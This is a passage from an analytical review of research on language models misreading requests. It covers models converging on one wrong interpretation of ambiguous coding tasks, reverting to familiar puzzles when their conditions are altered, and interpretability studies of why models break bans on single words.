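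Most programmers would probably agree with Claude. The integer rule may be an accident. The tutorial website w3resource has a Python exercise with almost the same wording, and its sample solution keeps only the integers. But the sample list is "Python", 3, 2, 4, 5, "version", which has no decimals, so whoever wrote the solution may only have wanted to skip the strings. Both readings return 5 for that list. There is no proof that the MBPP task came from this exercise, but the exercise shows how a shortcut in a solution can turn into a requirement once that solution becomes a benchmark's standard.

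Richter and Papadakis list eleven other MBPP tasks whose published descriptions are ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

### How often all the samples are wrong in the same way

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, none of which is a current frontier model. Besides MBPP, it used HumanEval (164 small functions) and LiveCodeBench (182 competition problems published after January 1, 2025). The researchers called a collapse detrimental if all ten programs behaved alike and none passed the benchmark's tests.

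Researchers generally treat the original descriptions in these benchmarks as clear, but detrimental collapse still affected 3% or more of HumanEval tasks, 10–16% of MBPP tasks and 18–32% of LiveCodeBench tasks, depending on the model. GPT-4.1-mini failed about 18% of the MBPP tasks in all ten attempts. In most of these failures (11% of all MBPP tasks), the ten wrong programs behaved alike, so comparing them would not have revealed any disagreement.

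Richter and Papadakis then repeated the experiment with unclear descriptions. For MBPP they used the ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions by Larbi and colleagues. For the other two benchmarks they used underspecified versions from *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026). The tests stayed the same. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's results as percentages of tasks.

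| Description | All ten alike | All ten alike and wrong | Alike and wrong with the original description |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1 | 32.3 | 11.1 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1 | 49.7 | 11.1 |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 76.2 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 53.3 | 31.9 | 32.4 |

Across all three models, detrimental collapse affected 23–55% of the unclear MBPP tasks, up to 5.5 times the rate with the original descriptions.

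Unclear descriptions made the models' programs differ more on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chance that two of its programs differ on a random test input rose by a factor of 2.79. Such differences are therefore useful evidence of an unclear request, but with ten samples, at least half of the unclear MBPP tasks showed none.

HumanEval descriptions usually include examples, which can make up for missing words. In one task, the function must insert a number between every two neighboring elements of a list. The unclear version says only to insert the number into the list, but it still shows 1, 2, 3 becoming 1, 4, 2, 4, 3. A model that writes the same program every time has probably used the example. This helps explain why GPT-4.1-mini's programs were all alike on 76.2% of these tasks but alike and wrong on only 11.0%.

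LiveCodeBench problems repeat even more of their content, and making their descriptions unclear barely changed the average result. Akli and colleagues give the example of finding the smallest sum of *n* distinct positive integers in which no two add up to *k*. Without the words "distinct positive", the sum could be arbitrarily low. But the problem still gives 18 as the answer for *n* = 5 and *k* = 4, which rules out both repeated and negative numbers. The average also stayed nearly flat because altering the descriptions fixed about as many LiveCodeBench solutions as it broke.

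The 32% figure for LiveCodeBench therefore has little to do with unclear wording. The benchmark's problems are hard, and a model can make the same mistake ten times. Most of these failures probably come from inability rather than misreading, although the measure counts both as detrimental collapse.

### Detecting unclear requests by disagreement

ClarifyGPT asks the user a question when the model's programs disagree, and SpecFix repairs the description. Both depend on disagreement, so if the model always settles on one reading, neither can detect that the request is unclear. The same problem affects methods that choose the most common behavior among many programs or treat agreement as a sign of correctness. They would give the highest confidence to a mistake that the model makes every time.

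Richter and Papadakis simulated such a conversation with GPT-4.1-mini. A second model, which had the correct program, played the user. Whenever the sampled programs disagreed, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question and the simulated user answered it. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the pass rate rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after about four, still well below the 75.8% reached with the original descriptions. On the contradictory tasks, the pass rate rose only from 11.2% to 13.8%.

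In 23.0% of the ambiguous tasks, the model returned a wrong program without a clarifying question. When it did produce a question, the question could still be about the wrong detail, because the method builds questions from differences between the sampled programs. If two programs both leave out decimals and differ only on empty lists, the question will be about empty lists.

The paper also reports that detrimental collapse grew during these conversations, from 23.0% to 48.7% on the ambiguous tasks. This increase is mostly a result of the stopping rule rather than of harm done by the questions. The conversation continues until all the programs agree, so by the end every failure counts as a detrimental collapse. The final pass rate and the final collapse rate add up to 100% on all five sets of tasks.

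In real use there are no benchmark tests, so a tool has to generate its own test inputs. With 1,000 generated inputs per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's detrimental collapse rate rose slightly on most unclear task sets, by up to 14%, because the generated inputs were worse at separating wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell by about half.

Collapse onto one reading also occurs outside programming. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested five models on 539 factual questions, each missing a key detail needed to answer it. The models almost never asked for the missing detail. They chose one reading and answered it with apparent confidence, which made standard uncertainty scores misleadingly low. All 16 scoring methods performed worse on average when these questions were included, and a smaller check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found a similar decline.

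One alternative is to sample readings instead of answers. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) asked a model to list different ways to clarify a question, merged those with the same meaning, and measured how varied the remaining readings were. This avoids a problem they call suppression, where a model gives the same answer for readings that it can tell apart. The method ranked an ambiguous input above a clear one 63.34% of the time, compared with 60.85% for the best method based on answers and 50% for guessing. It also used much less compute, but it is still a weak detector of ambiguity, and it will miss the reading the user wants if the model can't think of it.

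A model may be able to produce several readings of a request and still strongly favor one. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found that larger, more capable models tend to produce more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question. But they don't necessarily write more varied programs. When Richter and Papadakis took ten samples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on one reading more often than the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini on all three unclear versions of MBPP.

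### Whether models notice the ambiguity

Instead of inferring ambiguity from disagreement, one can simply ask the model whether a request is unclear. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, did this with Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 programming tasks. Each task has four unclear versions, one for each type of ambiguity:

- **Lexical:** a word has several meanings. A "pattern" in a string could be a literal piece of text or a search expression with wildcards.
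- **Syntactic:** the grammar allows several readings. In "sort the list and return the unique elements in it", the word "it" could refer to the sorted list or the original.
- **Semantic:** a whole phrase has several meanings. Removing "duplicate occurrences" from 1, 2, 2, 3 could leave 1, 2, 3 or only 1, 3.
- **Vagueness:** a necessary detail is missing, such as which digits of a number to multiply.

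DeepSeek-V3 wrote the unclear versions and screened them in a separate step. People then checked all 1,312 versions of 328 tasks, which took over 246 hours. A version passed only if the original meaning was still plausible and at least one other reading led to a different program. People did not individually check the other 3,904 versions in this way.

Yang and colleagues tested six models, all from January 2025 or earlier, using the original tasks' tests. Ambiguity lowered the share of correct first attempts by 7.22 percentage points on average, and by 32.35 in the worst case. GPT-4 accounts for about half of the total decline, and without it the average is about 4.2 points. On tasks from BigCodeBench, one of the two source benchmarks, GPT-4's score fell by 27–32 points for all four types of ambiguity, while no other model's fell by much more than 10. Such a large and uniform drop may have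 a cause other than ambiguity, such as a change in how GPT-4 formatted its code, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

Each model's programs for the same task also differed more often when the task was ambiguous. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of programs by which tests each one passed. In the tasks from HumanEval, the share of pairs with different results rose from 14.09% to 28.29% for GPT-4 and from 6.83% to 17.45% for DeepSeek-V3. They emphasize this increase, while Richter and Papadakis emphasize the agreement that remains. The two results are compatible, because more than 80% of DeepSeek-V3's pairs still had the same results on the ambiguous versions.

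When the researchers asked whether a description was ambiguous, most of the models labeled far too many clear descriptions as ambiguous. Claude 3.5 flagged at least 93.9% of the ambiguous descriptions of every type, but only about half of the descriptions it flagged were ambiguous. Because the test had one clear description for each ambiguous one, a model that always answered "ambiguous" would do equally well. Larbi and colleagues got somewhat better results with their own unclear descriptions. The best model they tested scored 0.47 at separating clear descriptions from unclear ones, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

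Models were also poor at identifying what was ambiguous. For syntactic ambiguities in the human-checked BigCodeBench tasks, Claude 3.5 gave a general warning without finding the ambiguous phrase 73.2% of the time. It did better with semantic ambiguities, offering suitable readings or clarification options in 61.0% of cases. Some of the false alarms may be justified, since published descriptions counted as clear can have real gaps, as the mixed-list task does. Still, users have little reason to read a warning that appears on nearly every request.

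### When the hidden test demands an arbitrary reading

All the failure rates above depend on tests that the model isn't shown. If a request allows several programs but the tests accept only one, a model can fail despite making a sensible choice. Perhaps these studies mostly measure how often a model's reading of a request matches the benchmark author's.

In many cases the objection is right. Orchid's vague version of one HumanEval task asks for "the product of the digits". The original task was to multiply only the odd digits, so the expected answer for 3526 is 15, while almost anyone would answer 180. The "duplicate occurrences" example has the same problem. The HumanEval task is to remove every number that occurs more than once, so a program that keeps one copy of each fails the tests, even though that is what people usually mean by removing duplicates. Both descriptions passed the human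 check because the original reading only had to be possible, not the most likely one.

Some of the MBPP versions omit or contradict what the tests require. Larbi and colleagues shortened "get the n smallest items from a dataset" to "get items from a dataset", and no reader could recover the missing part. A contradictory version asks for the *n* smallest items "but return one item only". The tests still expect *n* items, so a model that obeys the last instruction fails. This helps explain why detrimental collapse was highest on the contradictory tasks, and it means the 55% at the top of the range is weak evidence of how badly models read ordinary requests.

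Better tests would solve only part of this. EvalPlus, the project behind MBPP+, removed some tasks because their original tests were wrong. But in the tasks with deleted details, the tests are correct for the original description, and the new description doesn't determine the answer. If the tests used a different reading, models that default to the original one would fail instead.

The failures are still harmful despite this objection. A user who wants only the integers from a mixed list will get the wrong program every time, with no sign that the request could be read another way. How often this happens depends on how many users want the less common reading, which these benchmarks can't measure. Always including decimals is a good default if 95% of users want them, though it fails the other 5%. If users are evenly split, any silent default fails half of them.

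The objection barely affects the finding about agreement. Checking whether ten programs behave alike requires test inputs but not expected outputs, so it doesn't matter which reading the benchmark's author preferred. The descriptions do need to be unclear, and Larbi and colleagues found that 93% of theirs had the intended defect even before making repairs. On the unclear MBPP versions, all ten programs agreed between 50.3% and 73.0% of the time. A tool that treats agreement as a sign of clarity would accept all of these cases without asking a question, including those where the model's default was sensible.

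## When a familiar problem replaces the one that was asked

A model can also answer the wrong question when the prompt has only one sensible reading. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another, and the best strategy is to switch to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, a 2026 paper on probability puzzles, included a version in which the contestant should not switch. Several models still recommended switching.

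In this kind of failure, the prompt contains everything needed to reach the right answer, but it closely resembles a problem that is common in training data, and the model solves that problem instead. There is no missing detail to add, unlike in the mixed-list task, whose description never said what to do with decimals. Coding agents have similar habits, which can override a developer's rules.

### Altered mathematics problems and puzzles

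Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, gave the first systematic account of this failure, which they call reasoning rigidity. Their test, ReasoningTrap, has 164 problems, 84 of which are competition mathematics problems with an unusual condition added. To make these, GPT-4o-mini generated five changes to each of 220 original problems, and o4-mini and a human reviewer threw out changes that made a problem contradictory or unsolvable, or that left the solution the same.

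The other 80 are variations on ten classic puzzles, changed to make the answer trivial. In one, the task is to measure exactly 3 gallons of water with jugs that hold 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons, which only requires filling the 3-gallon jug.

Another example starts from the rabbit puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence. In the original, a newborn pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, so the number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of pairs stays at one. A model without long reasoning gave this answer. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning but dismissed it as trivial. It then assumed that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, as the newborn pair is in the original puzzle, and went back to Fibonacci growth.

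The researchers compared models from seven families with and without long reasoning and sampled 16 answers per problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the altered puzzles for six of the families.

| Without long reasoning | Correct | With long reasoning | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | Qwen3-32B, thinking | 37.2 |
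| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | Qwen3-235B, thinking | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54.0 | DeepSeek R1 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.2 | QwQ-32B | 38.4 |

Three of the six models did much worse with long reasoning. It made little difference to Gemini and DeepSeek, and QwQ-32B did better than the model it was built from.

Not every wrong answer is a return to the familiar problem, and Jang and colleagues don't report what share of them were. Instead they measured how much of the reasoning resembled the original solution:

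contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution than to the new one ÷ all paragraphs

Accuracy hardly changed until this ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. So a model can spend quite a lot of its reasoning on the familiar problem and still recover. The measure is crude because it compares paragraphs by how similar their text is, so a paragraph explaining why the Fibonacci sequence doesn't apply might count as contaminated.

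On the mathematics problems the drop looks even worse. Qwen3-32B with reasoning solved 72.8% of the original problems from the AIME, an American high school competition, but only 29.6% of the altered ones. However, some of the answer keys are wrong. One altered problem asks for every real *x* such that

(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2

and the key gives 3 and −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3. Another problem uses the integers from 1 to 9 once each, with *a* to *f* consecutive in some order, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def) / (ghi). The worked solution arrives at 1/36. A smaller value is (1·5·6 − 2·3·4) / (7·8·9), which is 1/84.

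These are two of the six altered mathematics problems that the paper prints as samples. A third asks for a minimum that doesn't exist. If the other 78 problems are similar, much of the measured failure is correct mathematics marked wrong, and better solvers would lose the most points. The puzzle results are more trustworthy, though they rest on only ten puzzles.

### Riddles without the trick

People might fall for altered puzzles too. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 pairs of riddles. In one genuine riddle, someone must choose between three doors, which lead to a room on fire, an assassin, and a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The lion's door is safest because the lion has starved to death. In the altered version, the first door leads to "a room of nothing" and the lion hasn't eaten in three days, so the first door is safest.

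Nine models answered all 60 riddles ten times each, and 100 people answered three of each kind. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the genuine ones. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for wordplay or some other trick. This measures reversion more directly than anything in ReasoningTrap, although a model may have made up a new trick rather than repeated the old one.

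The researchers also checked whether models failed on the altered riddles because they had memorized the originals. They gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. This pattern would not appear if the models just found the altered riddles hard.

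A model that has memorized a riddle doesn't always give the old answer when the riddle is altered. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each recite 43% of the riddles almost perfectly, more than any other model. By the study's estimates, Opus solved 30.1% of the altered riddles and Gemini solved 91.1%. The study doesn't explain the difference.

The comparison with people is less informative than it seems, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. The remaining participants had no memorized answer to repeat, and people who know the lion riddle well might do worse. All nine models also answered with thinking turned off, so the scores measure only their quick answers.

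### Opposite instructions and model size

Familiar tasks can have the same effect as familiar puzzles. Farajidizaji and Raina told Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They calculated the failure rate using only questions a model could already answer.

The arithmetic results show why it matters to measure competence separately. On a dataset called MultiArith, the smallest model gave the ordinary, undoubled answer to only 14.8% of the questions when told to double it. The rate was low mostly because the model was bad at arithmetic, not because it followed the instruction. When asked normally, it solved only 8.7% of the questions, and on the ones it could solve, it failed to double the answer 60.7% of the time.

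Larger models were generally much better at following the reversed instruction. On movie reviews, the failure rate fell from 93.6% for the model with 0.8 billion parameters to 8.6% for the one with 27 billion. But the 2-billion-parameter model did worse than the smallest one on all three multiple-choice datasets. On MultiArith, the largest model failed 17.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the 9-billion-parameter one.

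Wording mattered most for mid-sized models. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average failure rate of 57.3% over three phrasings of the same instruction, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points. Given that spread, at least one phrasing must have worked nearly every time and at least one must have failed on most examples, so the average is a poor guide to how often the model fails with any particular phrasing.

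For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, the researchers turned thinking off and took the answer from the model's first token, so the model couldn't write out the right answer and then avoid it. The results are good evidence of a strong habit in small models, but weaker evidence that the models would fail if they could work through the task before answering.

### Missed, discarded or corrected

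There are three main explanations for why a model gives the familiar answer. It may fail to register the altered condition. It may register the condition and then discard it, which is non-compliance. Or it may treat the condition as the user's mistake and correct it, which is a misreading.

If a model never registers a condition, changing that condition should hardly affect its answer. *The Model Says Walk* (a March 2026 study) tested this by asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. Driving is the only sensible answer, because the car has to be there, but six of the seven models preferred walking. As the distance varied, the models' preference followed much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Changing the goal had small and inconsistent effects. This suggests that the goal barely influenced the choice, but the need to bring the car is only implied in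 the prompt, and a model could easily miss that and still register a condition that is stated explicitly.

A model that discards a condition should instead state it correctly and then ignore it. ReasoningTrap used a judge model to look for signs of this in the first 15 paragraphs of each response. By the judge's count, Qwen3-32B with reasoning grasped the condition in 96.3% of its attempts at the puzzles but solved only 38.3% of those. Jang and colleagues conclude that the models understand the conditions and override them. The evidence is a bit weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they asked the judge only whether part of the response resembled the correct solution, so a model could pass by mentioning the right idea as one of several possibilities.

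Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner test in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*. They wrote pairs of problems, mostly in atmospheric science, in which a textbook formula works for one problem and fails for the other. For example, the warming effect of carbon dioxide rises almost linearly when the concentration changes slightly, but not when it doubles. For a doubling, the linear formula gives 5.35 watts per square meter, while the correct figure is 3.71.

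Because the wrong formula gives a specific number, the researchers could count reversions directly. Across 16 setups of open models, between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of that number. The researchers also asked DeepSeek V4 Flash whether the standard formula applied to each problem. When it answered wrongly on problems outside the formula's range, it gave the standard formula's value about as often if it had said the formula was invalid (53%) as if it had said the formula was valid (52%).

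In many cases, the model may have used the wrong formula because it couldn't come up with the right one, which is closer to inability than to non-compliance. A plain warning that the standard formula didn't hold recovered at most 8.4 percentage points of accuracy for any setup, while supplying the right formula closed most of the gap. On a group of 17 formulas, supplying the right one raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 23% to 97%. But a missing formula can't explain the infertile rabbits, where the correct answer requires no special knowledge.

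The "user's mistake" explanation has the most direct support in models' output. One prompt in ReasoningTrap included a statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi (a well-known puzzle about moving disks between pegs). A model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. Jang and colleagues call this input distrust. They distinguish it from producing one alternative interpretation after another, as with the rabbits, and from paying attention to only part of the instructions.

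Models can blame the user for errors the user didn't make. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (August 2026) secretly replaced the word "the" in a model's own answer with an unrelated word. When the replacement was "doormat", Qwen2.5-14B wrote that this seemed to be a typo and told the user what they had "likely meant". A larger Qwen model treated the odd word as its own mistake and apologized.

Distrust of the prompt probably accounts for some of the failures but not most of them, although the faulty answer keys make it hard to say how much. If it were the main cause, telling the model that the prompt contains no errors should mostly fix the problem. Jang and colleagues tried three such hints on Qwen3-32B, and accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, still far below the 72.8% on the originals. Some distrust is also reasonable, since users make typos and ReasoningTrap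 itself contains errors that a careful solver ought to question.

A model may also notice a problem, mention it and carry on, without claiming that the user made a mistake. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that can't work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. GLM-5.1 missed the problem in 28.6% of cases, noticed it and declined in 27.1%, and noticed it but went ahead in 44.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 failed more often by missing the problem (31.1% of cases) than by noticing it and going ahead (13.5%). A remedy that works for one of these models may therefore do little for the other.

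A model may register a condition without mentioning it, so researchers have also studied models' internals by measuring attention and running experiments on forbidden words.

### How the strongest models of 2026 do

The ReasoningTrap scores come from early-2025 models and are a poor guide to current ones. The strongest models now do far better on similar tests, at least when they have time to reason. On 46 problems that Ran and colleagues built to trap anyone using the standard method, GPT-5.5 scored 78.3% with thinking off. With thinking on, every frontier model they tested scored between 97% and 99%. These results show that long reasoning doesn't have to make this failure worse, though it did for several models in 2025.

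Models have made similar progress on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, including trick questions. An early reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 41.7%, well below the 83.7% average of nine people. By September 8, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). The human baseline is very small, and the questions cover more than altered classics, but neither limitation explains such a large improvement in the models' scores.

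Results on impossible requests are less encouraging. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested, and it avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. They kept the requests that a strong reasoning model had failed, so the figure doesn't measure how often models fall into the trap in ordinary use. It shows that people can still find many such requests that a model released in 2026 mishandles.

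A model can also score better without getting better at judging when a familiar method applies. Ran and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models on their problems, rewarding correct answers. The models learned to solve many problems where the standard formula fails, but they became worse at saying whether the formula applied to those same problems. The gap between how often they rejected the formula when it was invalid and how often they rejected it when it was valid shrank by 9.5 percentage points for one model and 15.2 for the other.

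## What happens inside the model when an instruction fails

When a model breaks a clear instruction, its output rarely shows why. The instruction may never have registered, or something else may have outweighed it. The judge in ReasoningTrap could use only the models' written reasoning. With an open model, which anyone can download and run, researchers can look for the instruction's effect in the model's internal calculations.

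A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates these lists in steps called layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into the list for the current token. A feed-forward network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for each possible next token. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes.

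### Banning the most natural answer

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied a very simple instruction, a ban on one word. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 7 billion parameters and 28 layers. Each of the 2,500 prompts asks for a single word and has one natural answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___". The prompts cover idioms, facts, everyday knowledge, short descriptions and surreal scenes. To check them, Rana had a second language model answer each prompt without seeing the intended word, and kept only those where its answer matched that word.

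Every prompt comes in two versions. Both tell the model to answer with exactly one English word, and one of them also forbids the natural answer by name. Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model gives the word when there is no ban, and calls this "semantic pressure". It includes different capitalizations of the word but not longer words, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". Rana then sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place, 40,000 in total, and fitted a curve for the probability *p* that an answer contains the forbidden word:

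p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If P₀ is 0.1, the sum in the brackets is −2.674 and the predicted rate of breaking the ban is about 6%. If P₀ is 0.9, the sum is −0.466 and the predicted rate is about 39%. The observed rates were similar, with the model using the forbidden word in 5% of answers when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more.

So the ban has a large effect. Even for a word the model would otherwise give every time, the curve predicts that the model would break the ban only 45% of the time. But the curve never falls below 5%, which implies that forbidding a word makes it more likely if the model would otherwise give it less than about 6% of the time. A fitted curve is least reliable at its ends, but other results in the study also suggest that a ban can backfire.

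P₀ predicts the average violation rate well but is much less accurate for individual prompts. Among prompts with the same P₀, some almost always led to a violation and others almost never did. To find out how these prompts differ, Rana compared the model's activations in the two groups. In this comparison, a prompt counts as a failure if the model's top-ranked answer contains the forbidden word, and 624 prompts failed.

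### The last six layers

Researchers can convert an earlier layer's activations directly into next-token probabilities to estimate what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. In every group of prompts, the forbidden word's probability was close to zero for the first 22 layers. It rose only in the last six, where it also began to differ between failures and successes.

The separation is clearest when P₀ is at least 0.8. Without the ban, the word's average probability was nearly the same in the prompts that would go on to fail (0.94) and the ones that would succeed (0.93). With the ban, it was 0.86 in the failures and 0.22 in the successes. These figures cover only the first token of the word, which other words may share.

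Rana also split the forbidden word's final score into the amounts each component added or subtracted. In the last layer, the feed-forward network added 12.4 points in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The feed-forward difference (2.77 points before rounding) is enough to multiply the word's odds against any other token by about 16, compared with about 1.5 for the attention difference. But the feed-forward network works on what earlier steps pass to it, so its larger contribution in failures could result from attention bringing in less useful information about the ban a few layers earlier.

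The patching experiment used 250 of the prompts. Rana ran each one with the ban but replaced the activations at the point where the answer begins with those from the run without the ban, one layer at a time. Up to layer 17 (counting from zero), this changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. For prompts where the model had obeyed the ban, the increase was at most 0.07 at layer 25, then rose to 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27.

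The figure for layer 27 is guaranteed, because replacing the last layer's activations reproduces the answer the model gives without the ban. The result at layer 25 is more informative. The patch leaves the rest of the prompt untouched, so the two remaining layers can still use the ban. They undid most of the patch's effect, which is good evidence that the final layers can apply the ban almost on their own.

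In failures, the same replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so on average the ban had made the word more likely in these prompts. This average isn't typical of failures in general, because Rana chose equal numbers of prompts from five ranges of P₀. The highest range accounts for 70% of all failures but supplied only about a fifth of the patched ones. In that range, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.19 on average, which wasn't enough to keep the model from using the word.

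### Outweighed, barely registered or counterproductive

Across all 624 failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 in 40% of cases, lowered it by 0.1 or less in 33%, and raised it in 27%. Only the 40% are clear cases in which the instruction influenced the model as intended but was too weak.

Some of the 33% probably belong with them. When a word is almost certain, a strong effect can look tiny if it is measured as a change in probability. If the ban lowers a word's probability from 0.999 to 0.95, the odds fall from 999:1 to 19:1, a factor of more than 50, but Rana's classification would count this as little change. So it is hard to say how often the ban failed to register.

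Most surprisingly, the ban sometimes raised the word's probability. This happened in 27% of failures but only 13% of successes. Among failures with P₀ below 0.2, the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. Rana explains this as priming, in which mentioning a word makes the model more likely to produce it.

Much of that pattern follows from how the study defines failure. If a word starts with a probability below 0.2 and ends up as the model's top choice, its probability has almost certainly risen. Rana acknowledges that the definition explains part of the gap between failures and successes, but argues that it doesn't explain the rise at low P₀. It probably explains most of that rise. Better evidence for priming is that in 62 of 1,004 prompts, a word the model was unlikely to give became its first choice after the prompt forbade it. The questions never contained the word, so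 it appeared only in the ban. In some cases, the ban may have given away the answer to an obscure question.

Rana suggests leaving the forbidden word out of the instruction, for example by forbidding all city names instead of "Paris", and filtering the output when a violation would be serious. The first suggestion is reasonable but untested, and it wouldn't help in the many cases where the word was already the obvious answer.

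### The white bear

People who try not to think of a white bear often end up thinking of it more, which psychologists call ironic rebound. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each of their roughly 5,000 prompts names a topic, tells the model not to mention a certain word, and continues with up to 1,024 tokens of extra text. They report a rebound right after the instruction. It was strongest when the extra text was related to the topic and weakest when the extra text repeated what came before. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

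The main measure makes this result hard to interpret. Mann and colleagues compare the word's probability shortly after the ban with its probability after the longest stretches of extra text, when they assume the ban has worn off. But a word that has just appeared is usually more likely to recur than one that appeared a thousand tokens ago, whether or not the prompt forbade it. Much of the "rebound" may therefore come from the word having been mentioned recently. Some of the nine models also had no instruction tuning, so there was little reason to expect them to obey a ban.

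To find the source of the effect, the researchers switched off attention heads one at a time. Each head is a separate unit that carries out attention within a layer. Heads in the first eight layers mostly made the forbidden word less likely. The heads that made it more likely were concentrated in layers 12–17, and about 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound. Developers might be able to fix the problem by changing a few heads, though the researchers didn't test this.

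Rana instead found the important differences in the last six layers. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Switching off a head also removes its influence on all later layers, while Rana's breakdown of the score counts only what each component adds directly. A middle-layer head that carries the forbidden word forward could therefore have a large effect when switched off but add little to the score directly. The models also differ in depth, so layer 15 of one isn't equivalent to layer 15 of another.

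### Conflicting results about attention

Three studies tested versions of the idea that a model fails to follow an instruction because it gives it too little attention, and each got a different result.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Where the study measured attention | Attention to the constraint in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Thinking Fails* | The answer meets fewer constraints with reasoning than without | While the model writes the answer | Lower |
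| Qi and colleagues | The answer to a mathematics problem is wrong | Throughout the response, in the last four layers | Higher |
| Rana | The answer contains the forbidden word | Just before the answer | About the same |

*When Thinking Fails* compares two runs of the same prompt, one where the model answers directly and one where it first reasons step by step. It measures the average attention each token of the constraints receives while the model writes its answer. Reasoning usually lowered this attention, and the drop was larger when reasoning made compliance worse than when it helped. The layer-by-layer comparison comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model.

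Some drop in attention is expected even if the model relies on the constraints as much as before, because attention weights add up to one and each token of the original prompt tends to get a smaller share after several hundred tokens of reasoning. That doesn't explain why the drop was larger in the cases that got worse, especially as the study found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and compliance. The result is suggestive, but only a correlation.

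Qi and colleagues tested models with constraints that the model's own earlier solution already met, and measured the model's attention to them. At each step of the new response, they found the smallest set of tokens that together received half the attention, and calculated how overrepresented the constraints were in that set. In seven models, the constraints got more attention in responses that turned out wrong than in correct ones, and the gap grew toward the end of the response.

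But a failure in this study means a wrong answer, so a model in the failed group may have followed its instructions perfectly. When the researchers required between 1 and 16 keywords, models satisfied more than 94% of these constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the constraints interferes with reasoning. The error could also come first, if a solution that has already gone wrong ends differently, for instance with more text about the required format. They didn't alter the attention to test which comes first.

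In Rana's study, when P₀ was at least 0.8, the forbidden word received 1.1% of the model's attention in failures and 1.2% in successes. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both. This comparison bears most directly on why models break instructions, because it sets actual violations against successes with similar P₀. But it covers only one moment and averages over all the heads in a layer, which could hide a difference in a few important heads.

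Even a clear difference in attention would be weak evidence about whether a model uses an instruction. An attention weight shows how much information the model takes from a token, but not what that information is or how later layers use it. For example, a model told not to say "Paris" needs information from that word to avoid it, but the same information could also prime the model to answer "Paris". In Rana's data, the forbidden word got more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this difference doesn't explain the failures. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Rana classified failures without checking how common the same signs were in successes. Rana has since added that check, corrected several other errors and rerun all the experiments.

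### Reasoning before the answer

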